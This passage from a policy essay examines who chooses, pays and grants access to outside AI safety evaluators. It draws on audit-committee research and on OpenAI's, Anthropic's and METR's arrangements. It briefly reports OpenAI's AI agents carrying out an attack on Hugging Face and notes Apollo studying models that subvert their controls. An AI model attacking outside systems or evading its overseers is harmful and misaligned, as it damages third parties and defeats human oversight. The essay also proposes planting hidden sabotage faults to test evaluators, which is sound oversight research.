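| Favourable finding on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

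The interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have made favourable findings either rarer or much more common. This makes the result less useful for AI, where safety evaluators mostly look for harms.

Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks of research quality, and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment). Cochrane concluded that differences in these measures can't explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways sponsors could introduce it, including how they frame the question, which results they publish and how they word the conclusion.

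Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, seems to overstate the case in calling this "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. Cochrane rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well. And sponsors often run the studies or help design them, so these figures can't show the effect of payment alone. Jiang and colleagues' study of S&P has a similar limit, because issuers who began paying for ratings could also take their business elsewhere.

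### Which changes have evidence behind them

| Change | Evidence for it separately | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let those who rely on the report choose | Mayhew and Pike found fewer independence violations | Laboratory market; the choosers were investors, not directors |
| Assign auditors at random while the firm pays | Pensamiento and Valdés found less leniency than when the firm chose | Young volunteers; weaker results in the second study |
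| Have someone else pay, with the choice already out of the firm's hands | Mixed: no benefit in the laboratory, but 8% more violations reported in Short and colleagues | The factory data aren't from an experiment |
| Reward accuracy | More accurate reports in the laboratory and probably in Gujarat | Tested only on top of other changes |
| Check the work again | A hint from Gujarat | Mostly tested as part of the package |
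| Refuse the fee but let the firm choose | None | Nobody seems to have tested it |

Of the single changes, no longer letting the assessed firm choose its evaluator has the best evidence, though all of it comes from laboratory experiments. The most impressive field result came from combining this change with a central pool, adequate fees and back-checks. There is less reason to think that changing who pays would achieve much if the developer still chose the evaluator.

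None of these studies had a committee of the assessed firm's own directors choose the auditor. Supporters of safety committees have to assume that directors would behave more like investors, or like an independent third party, than like management. Researchers have examined this assumption by studying real audit committees, but not in controlled experiments.

### From pollution readings to AI models

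Pollution is much easier to check than AI safety. Duflo's back-checkers could measure the same chimney again with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI evaluators can honestly disagree, which probably makes bias easier to hide, so who chooses the evaluator could matter more in AI than it did in Gujarat.

But the abuses in Gujarat were also unusually crude. Many auditors seem to have invented readings for a fee too low to cover the real work. There is no sign that METR, Apollo or any other well-known AI evaluator does anything like this, so a reform that cut false reports by 80% in Gujarat would have much less dishonesty to remove in AI. The milder pressures in the laboratory experiment may be a better guide, but the volunteers played for tokens over six rounds and had no careers to protect.

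Random assignment would also be harder for AI evaluations. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do the same job. AI has few evaluators, and they specialize, so a lottery would have few candidates for each assignment. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client.

The results on emissions apply better to AI. More accurate reports changed what the dirtiest plants did because those plants risked a penalty. An accurate report about a dangerous model may change little if nobody can delay its release.

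California's planned register of AI auditors could fail in the same way as Gujarat's strict rules. Auditors in Gujarat had to be certified, were rotated and could be struck off, but they still invented readings. The regulator didn't trust the reports enough to read them closely, so auditors risked little by filing false ones.

### A trial for AI evaluators

A trial could answer this question for AI by separately varying who chooses the evaluator and who pays. It would randomly assign each assessment an evaluator chosen by management, by the safety committee or at random, and paid by either the developer or a central pool. This gives six combinations, including one in which management chooses the evaluator but the pool pays. Every evaluator would get the same fee, time, computing power and access to the model, so that none of these could explain a difference in the reports.

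The pressure on evaluators comes from who chose them and who will decide about their next job, so they would have to know both. The trial should therefore last at least three rounds. After each round, whoever chose the evaluator would read the report and either keep the evaluator or replace it.

A second team would then test an identical copy of the model without knowing who had hired the first team or what it had found. The two teams would often disagree for honest reasons. But if evaluators chosen by management were regularly more reassuring than the second team, and those chosen by the committee weren't, the hiring rule would be the likely cause. Readers who didn't know the hiring rule could also write their own conclusions from each set of results, which could be compared with the evaluator's summary to see whether it was too favorable.

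For some assessments, the organizers could go further and set the correct answer in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. An independent lab could train a hidden fault, such as a tendency to sabotage code in rare circumstances, into some copies of a model and leave other copies unchanged. An evaluator that missed the fault, or reported one that wasn't there, would be clearly wrong. Management mustn't know which copies have the fault, because an executive who knew it was artificial would have no reason to mind a bad report.

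The hardest part of the trial is finding enough assessments. Suppose that evaluators chosen by management miss 20% of planted faults and those chosen by a committee miss 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 200 independent tests under each of the three ways of choosing, or 600 in all. That is far more than the 166 or so outside evaluations in the ICML study. If the effect were as large as in Gujarat, 40 tests under each would be enough. Testing whether payment matters only when management also chooses the evaluator would take several times as many.

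Organizers could manage with fewer evaluators by having each one work under several hiring rules, as some audit firms did in Gujarat. Comparing the same evaluator's reports under different rules removes the effect of differences in skill and strictness between evaluators. Organizers could also start with university teams and small, openly available models, which would cost much less. But students testing a small model have less to lose than a company whose biggest client is OpenAI, so finding a small effect among students wouldn't be very reassuring.

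Relying on volunteers is another problem, because the developers that agree to take part might be those with the least to hide. The regulator in Gujarat avoided this by writing to the plants to tell them which rules applied. A government that makes AI audits compulsory could do the same by introducing the new rules for hiring auditors in stages and choosing by lottery which developers go first.

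## Do committees really choose, or does management?

That trial would compare evaluators hired by management with those hired by safety committees, so it assumes the committees choose independently of management. The earlier example about contract renewals made the same assumption.

American companies have faced this problem since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put audit committees in charge of auditors. Researchers have asked auditors and directors who really chooses the auditor, followed one company as it chose, and studied what happened to fees and audits afterwards.

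### Who picks the auditor

Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed 30 managers and partners from three of the four biggest audit firms. They had done similar interviews in 1999 and 2000, so they could compare the answers. The auditors said that audit committees had become more active, better informed and more powerful, but they still thought management had more say than the committee over hiring and firing the auditor. They also found many committees reluctant to settle disputes between auditors and executives, though the law had made this part of the committees' job.

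The pressure on an auditor depends on who the auditor thinks is in charge. Some committees may have overruled executives without their auditors knowing, but an auditor who believes the finance chief decides will try to keep the finance chief happy, even if that belief is wrong.

Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013) interviewed 22 experienced American directors for *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation* and heard a similar account. The directors thought the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made audit committees better monitors, mainly by requiring financial expertise and internal controls, but they also said that management was actively involved in starting and running the appointment process. They disagreed about how far a committee should go in resolving accounting disputes, because they read the law differently. These samples are small, but directors have good reason to make their own committees sound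 strong, so their agreement with the auditors about management's role is telling.

Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, studied how one company and the audit firms bidding for its work tried to win each other over. The audit committee formally had the power to choose, but management ran the process, and the bidders tried to show executives how responsive they would be. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but it suggests how a committee can lose control without anyone breaking the rules. Somebody has to write the invitation to bid, arrange the meetings, answer the bidders' questions and compare their offers, and part-time directors are unlikely to do this work themselves.

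Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2015) found in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection* that executives still influenced the choice of auditor after the law changed. This influence was associated with signs that the auditor later became less independent. The finding is a correlation, and companies with dominant executives may differ in other ways that affect their audits.

### Who sets the fee

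*Who's Really in Charge?* (Beck and Mauldin, 2014) compares the influence of audit committees and finance chiefs during the recession of the late 2000s, when companies were under pressure to cut costs. Audit fees fell further at companies with more powerful finance chiefs, and less at companies with more powerful committees. Each side affected fees mainly when the other was weak.

Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* goes too far in reporting this as proof that the committee's role was "more of a hope than a reality", since powerful committees did make a difference. But Mauldin told Whitehouse (2014) that at many companies the finance chief still "calls the shots". Beck and Mauldin worry that the law may give investors a false sense of security about auditors' independence.

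A fee cut isn't always bad for an audit, because the old fee may have been too high. For AI, the finding is mostly a warning that a safety committee can formally control the budget and still give in to management on how much to spend.

### When committees protect the auditor

The best evidence for committees comes from what happens after an auditor issues a going-concern warning, which means the auditor seriously doubts that the company can stay in business for another year. The warning can scare off lenders and investors, so management may want to replace the auditor.

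Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, studied companies that had just received a going-concern warning from their auditor. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor if the audit committee's members were more independent of management, had more corporate governance experience and owned less of the company's stock. The link with independence grew stronger over time.

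These results predate Sarbanes-Oxley, so independent directors were protecting auditors before the law made audit committees responsible for hiring them. But companies with independent committees may have been better run in general, and companies close to bankruptcy are unusual.

*Audit Firm Appointments, Audit Firm Alumni, and Audit Committee Independence* (Lennox and Park, 2007) found that companies tended to hire audit firms where their own executives had once worked, but did so less often when the audit committee was more independent.

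The two sets of findings are consistent if committees are better at keeping an auditor than at finding one. Running a search takes staff and time, but directors can refuse to dismiss an auditor in a single meeting. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, because the evaluator in the earlier example lost money only if bad news made renewal less likely. Even if management ran the search, a committee that firmly controlled dismissal and renewal would remove much of the pressure on the evaluator. It would not stop management from picking a lenient evaluator, who would rarely need protection from dismissal.

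### What makes the power real

Directors need enough expertise to disagree with management. Sarbanes-Oxley encourages companies to put a financial expert on the audit committee, but executives may influence which expert joins. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, 2023) argues that powerful chief executives prefer experts with less experience, lower status or closer social ties to them. Earlier research linked such experts with less ability and willingness to stop executives from manipulating reported profits. A safety committee could have the same problem if its only AI expert were an old colleague of the chief executive.

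Committee members also need time. If a safety committee's four members each spend 200 hours a year on it, they have 800 hours between them, less than half of one full-time employee's year. In the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours. Without its own staff, the committee would have to rely on a summary from the managers it was supposed to check.

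The shortlist can matter more than the final vote. Imagine a committee that always picks the stricter of two shortlisted candidates, drawn from the ten evaluators in the discussion of public appointment, ranked from 1 (most lenient) to 10 (strictest). If management shortlists the two most lenient, the committee gets number 2. If an independent adviser draws the two at random, the committee gets someone ranked about 7.3 on average.

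Finally, even a committee with experts, staff and its own shortlist can be timid if the directors on it owe their seats to the chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The committee was hardly independent at first, because the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four directors. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were then Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee and the full board could delay a model's release over safety concerns.

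The committee gained stronger powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied before the change could go ahead, and they obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, sets out what the company agreed to:

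- the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees the corporation's safety and security practices;
- it has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security;
- it can require changes to reduce risks, or stop a model's release;
- its chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the corporation's board meetings;
- the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions;
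- the corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Formally, this is more power than most audit committees have over a company's products, and the committee has used some of it. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two model delays. Several other releases were delayed because it asked for more information, and Kolter said that nobody had resisted. OpenAI hasn't explained when or why this happened, and the delays could have lasted days or months.

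The committee's capacity is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff who help it oversee the corporation, although it has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework, its main rules for deciding whether a model is safe, to include the committee's power to overrule management and stop a release.

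The Hugging Face attack raised the same doubts. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its tests on 27 June but said there was no need to stop it, and in July the company took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The 2025 terms required that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI hadn't named one. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who has since joined the nonprofit's board, would meet the requirement if he doesn't also sit on the corporation's. He understands AI evaluation far better than most directors. But he founded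 the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, so he might have to stay out of any decision about hiring METR.

### Who chose the evaluators in OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four evaluators on 16 November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI chose them. No public source appears to credit the committee with the choice or identify who at the company made it.

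OpenAI also decided what it wanted evaluators to look at. Two months earlier, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it had published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

Transluce has described its terms in enough detail to show who holds each power in its six-week pilot.

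| Power | Who holds it in Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Making the agreement | OpenAI and Transluce |
| Approving Transluce's staff | OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Granting more access | OpenAI |
| Hearing disputes | An OpenAI contact first, then executives and the committee; Transluce can also go directly to the committee |
| Reading the unredacted findings | The committee |
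| Arranging the fuller assessment in 2027 | OpenAI and Transluce |

The committee's two powers are valuable. It will see findings that the public won't, including any about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can hear complaints from Transluce if executives are uncooperative. But Enron's auditors also met privately with directors, and they never used those meetings to voice their doubts. An evaluator that hopes to return in 2027 may hesitate to complain to OpenAI's board about a late reply or a missing file.

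OpenAI can have good reasons to screen visitors who will see its most sensitive systems. But the right to approve Transluce's staff also lets it turn away a particularly tough evaluator. Requiring the committee to confirm every rejection would slow the process slightly and make the right much harder to misuse.

The power over the 2027 assessment may matter most. The evidence from company auditors suggests that a committee helps most by protecting someone who has delivered bad news, which requires a say in whether that person is rehired. Transluce's terms don't appear to give the committee that say. If OpenAI's management disliked the report, it could let the talks lapse without dismissing anybody.

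The gap between the pilots and Altman's promise also suggests that management is setting the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says the access it received isn't comparable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, which may well happen. The committee may have approved the narrower terms, perhaps for security reasons, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said so.

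Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, had asked the committee to hold the company to Altman's promise. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside organizations. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. They dispute that they broke the rules.

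Outsiders can't settle who is right, but the committee could try. It could ask METR privately whether OpenAI's staff had become less forthcoming. The committee has an interest in the answer whatever it thinks of the dismissals, because an evaluator can't find much if the employees who understand a system are afraid to explain it. Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI for clear written rules on working with outsiders, which the committee could require. The committee doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

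### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, is a small group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic. A special class of stock lets them elect some of the company's directors, and that number rises over time to a majority. The trustees chose Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

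The Trust makes it harder for executives to influence who becomes a director, but it is further removed from evaluators than a safety committee is. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee executives, and executives deal with the evaluators, so a trustee who wanted a stricter evaluator might have to persuade the board first.

The Trust also isn't entirely independent of the company. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and they consult it when choosing their successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but trustees who want to keep their powers may be reluctant to anger shareholders.

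Anthropic's main rules on outside reviewers are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own framework for managing dangerous models. Under the February 2026 version, outsiders would review the company's risk reports in some circumstances, and the company would appoint reviewers who knew the field, had reason to be candid and were free of major conflicts. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic's executives would be poorly placed to judge whether a reviewer they had picked met them. The trustees could do this job well because they have no shares to protect, but there is no public sign that they chose METR or Accenture.

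The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its governance, and ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. Neither grade shows who picks the evaluators, so a developer could score well on both even if its executives chose all of them.

### Do directors want what management wants?

Carcello and Neal found that committees that owned less of the company protected auditors better, which is awkward for AI developers. Even if Kolter and his colleagues own no OpenAI shares, they would still have this problem, because the nonprofit they serve has a stake worth close to $200 billion. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year on causes such as curing diseases.

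The 2025 terms are meant to address this by ruling out shareholders' profits as a consideration in safety decisions. But a director could still sincerely believe that a richer nonprofit would do more good. It is also hard to check what a director was thinking.

Two directors who joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. That gives them the same mixed motives that Accenture has in assessing Anthropic. Neither is known to have joined the safety committee.

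Directors can also share management's view of the mission. Someone who thinks the world will be safer if a careful company stays ahead has an unselfish reason to avoid delays, and may be more stubborn about it than someone who only wants to make money. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for sometimes describing the mission as building AGI, which would make every delay look like a failure. Anthropic's directors may also be tempted to see delays this way, because the company has long argued that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

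Committee members also have reputations to protect. Once they have allowed a release, an evaluator who finds a serious danger in the model has also found their mistake, so they would have good reason to prefer an evaluator who looks only at future models. This is one argument for letting someone else choose who investigates an accident. The agreement with the attorneys general already partly does this, since it lets an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. That looks much like a skilled-person review in which the FCA appoints the reviewer.

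### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders can't attend a committee's meetings, but a developer could publish enough for them to judge whether its directors really chose the evaluator:

- the document that defines the committee's powers, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release;
- who drew up the shortlist, how many candidates were on it and which one management preferred;
- the dates when someone first approached the evaluator, when the committee approved it and when the contract was signed;
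- who signed the contract, and who can end or renew it;
- the number of people who work only for the committee, and the size of its budget;
- how many disputes reached the committee, and how often it sided with the evaluator;
- each member's shares in the developer, business with it and ties to the evaluator;
- why any evaluator left, with the evaluator's own account.

The dates of the committee's first meeting and the contract's signing would be especially useful because they are hard to explain away. If the committee first met after the signing, as the White House Accord's timetable allows, it could only have approved a choice that had already been made.

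The number of disagreements is harder to interpret. A committee that always accepts management's candidate may be weak, or management may have learned to propose only candidates the committee will like. Not For Private Gain suggests that OpenAI publish figures for the committee's funding and staff so that outsiders can track them from year to year. A committee with three full-time advisers would at least have had the staff to look for other candidates.

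A developer that doesn't want to embarrass the evaluators it turned down could publish only the number of candidates on its shortlist and give their names to a regulator. Evaluators could disclose some of the information themselves. Transluce plans to report which of its access requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions of its work. Either could also say who at OpenAI first contacted it and whether it had met the committee before signing.

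## Does control of access matter more than payment?

Even a committee that really chose its own evaluator would need the developer's staff to supply models, data and answers, whether or not the evaluator accepted fees.

The evaluator in the renewal example might work for free but value its access at $1 million a year. If the yearly chance that the developer renewed that access fell from 90% to 50%, the evaluator would still lose access worth an expected $8 million.

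Poor access, such as too little time for testing, can also weaken a report without putting any pressure on the evaluator. In April 2025 METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time, using only simple software to run it as an agent. It expected that more effort would have improved the model's performance, so its results may have understated o3's abilities.

A developer can also refuse access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, presumably the government's AI Security Institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. As with GPT-5.5, the institute had no legal power to require access.

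Developers also need evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outside assessments, few organizations can do them, and cutting off METR's access after a harsh report would look bad. An outright ban is therefore probably unlikely. But a developer could punish an evaluator in ways that are much harder to notice, such as giving it fewer models to test next time or taking a week longer to answer its questions.

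### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Both companies' chief executives promised employee-like access in September 2026. The terms that evaluators have since received differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| What evaluators can see | Roughly what an employee can | Selected parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, plus selected tests and records |
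| Talking to employees | About 15 interviews for the November report | Freely only with employees OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Who approves the evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI |
| What the developer can redact | Any non-public information, in the November report | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Power to block findings | None | None known | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
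| Freedom to describe the limits | Can say whether redactions affected its findings | Can explain its conditions and limitations | Can say what OpenAI refused and whether it mattered |

METR's terms look the most generous. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

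The redaction terms are less clear. EconoTimes describes a right to redact certain sensitive findings, which sounds narrow. But in the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which covers almost everything an evaluator goes inside a company to see. METR started that work in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so redactions in its later reports may be narrower.

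Apollo's team at OpenAI will study whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behavior, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

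The restrictions on talking to employees are unusual for people who supposedly work inside the company. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also has a process for giving them official statements about what they have learned informally.

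That process could prevent mistakes, since a remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date. It could also let OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of a report by declining to confirm it. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a planned test. An evaluator with employee-like access could look for the records, but one with narrower access may have to ask the company whether it did.

Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. Internal models are often the newest and most capable, so the public may learn the least about the most important models. The rule also lets OpenAI keep a worrying result private simply by not releasing the model. The safety committee will still see the result, and withholding a dangerous model may be right, but a model used only inside the company can still do damage.

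Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody forced it to, and notes that the pilots may well satisfy the White House Accord. But OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's much stronger promise.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's November report is the best test so far of how useful deep access is when the developer controls publication. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, roughly half a year of work for one person. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed employees.

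They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They were very unsure of this figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

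METR's best guess was that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes add together, then without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Readers can check only some of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

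The ambiguity of the hidden evidence makes this problem worse. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Because the field has no settled methods, another expert might have read the same evidence and arrived at 1.5 or 2.5.

The redactions didn't hide the main conclusion. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people called for new regulation in response. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon.

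Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this finding. But the company broadly agrees with it, and Amodei's case for slowing AI development depends on progress being fast. Investors also may not mind learning that Anthropic is improving its models twice as quickly. A finding that embarrassed the company and contradicted its public position would better test its willingness to let METR publish.

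METR might have produced such a finding if it had finished checking how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. METR hadn't reached a conclusion by then, so Anthropic wasn't reacting to a bad result. But Anthropic presumably knew, or could easily find out, what METR was likely to discover. A developer often knows the answer before the evaluator does, so it can end an inquiry early and still truthfully say that it never suppressed a finding.

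Bot Mutiny also points to METR's admission that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR still disclosed the redactions and the dropped check. Readers can't tell whether it would have put either point more strongly if its future access had been guaranteed.

### Can employees speak to evaluators?

An evaluator with all the right documents can still miss things that employees would have pointed out. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Employees may be reluctant to help after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

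OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they allegedly shared some of it with an outside AI safety organization. Bloomberg reported that at least part of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The researchers explained each case separately in their letter to the safety committee and two other groups. Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still writing some of the rules. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, said he had consulted his managers, coordinated with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang still had access to an executive's email after asking OpenAI to remove that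 access. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, and said nobody had raised with them a rumour about a board memo. They may have left out facts that would make OpenAI's decision look more reasonable. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished serious breaches or behaviour it had recently encouraged.

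Uncertainty about which conversations with METR are safe may matter more to other employees than the answer, because it gives them a reason to say less. The law would do little to protect them. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organization LawAI, told his followers that California generally protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to a private organization or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private organizations or the press, and he withheld judgment on the dismissals.

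The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI has kept working with METR, naming it as an embedded assessor six weeks later. Access did turn out narrower than Altman had promised, but OpenAI may have planned that from the start, so the dismissals aren't necessarily the cause.

Access had also been a problem before the dismissals. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and critics complained that the two groups had too little time and access. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks for its November assessment, though that was a planned study, not an emergency.

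### Reasons to limit access

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders, but a reason to leave something out of a published report may not justify withholding it from an evaluator, a committee or a regulator.

Security is the most convincing reason for developers to restrict access. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of detailed documentation of safeguards, which attackers could use to get around them. The Forum also points out that some technical systems are hard to share securely. Keeping a second copy of a model's weights in an evaluator's office would create another target for theft.

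But embedded evaluators use the developer's systems, which removes much of that danger. A developer can check their backgrounds and log what they open, as it does with its employees. If Anthropic can give six METR staff roughly the same access as its employees, security alone probably doesn't require limits as tight as OpenAI's. OpenAI may face different threats, and Anthropic's arrangement is only a few months old. But OpenAI hasn't explained why Apollo can't talk freely to an OpenAI employee who contacts it.

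Trade secrets are a better reason for redacting a public report than for refusing an evaluator access. Depending on the subject, the same redaction clause could remove almost nothing from one report and most of the evidence from another. A report on whether a model lies to users can usually describe the lies without helping a competitor, but a report on how a company improves its models so quickly can hardly avoid trade secrets.

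In late November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In its letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company said that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. It accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

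The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the information, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason doesn't cover confidential disclosure. Still, Anthropic could point to the RBS affair, in which another parliamentary committee published the full report. MPs could reduce the risk of publication by sending a technical expert to read the report at Anthropic's offices, without taking away a copy. The expert could tell them whether the hidden evidence supported METR's conclusions.

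Anthropic argues that publication could speed up its competitors. This is partly a safety argument, because faster competition could leave everyone less time to make models safe. But Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the secrecy, which is a good reason to let someone else judge each redaction, even if Anthropic is sincere.

Customer privacy is another reason to limit access. A business that gives confidential documents to an AI model hasn't agreed to let METR read them, and the developer may have promised not to show them to anyone outside the company. Developers don't appear to have given this reason for the terms in the table, and it would justify only some of them, since privacy has little to do with whether an engineer can explain how a safety test works. Where records do contain customer data, developers could remove customers' details, or let evaluators search the records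 for suspicious behaviour without reading every conversation.

Access also costs money, since repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. The Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times, and in the depth, most likely to produce useful results. That's sensible as long as someone other than management can decide that a developer has brought them in too late.

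### What a committee would need to control

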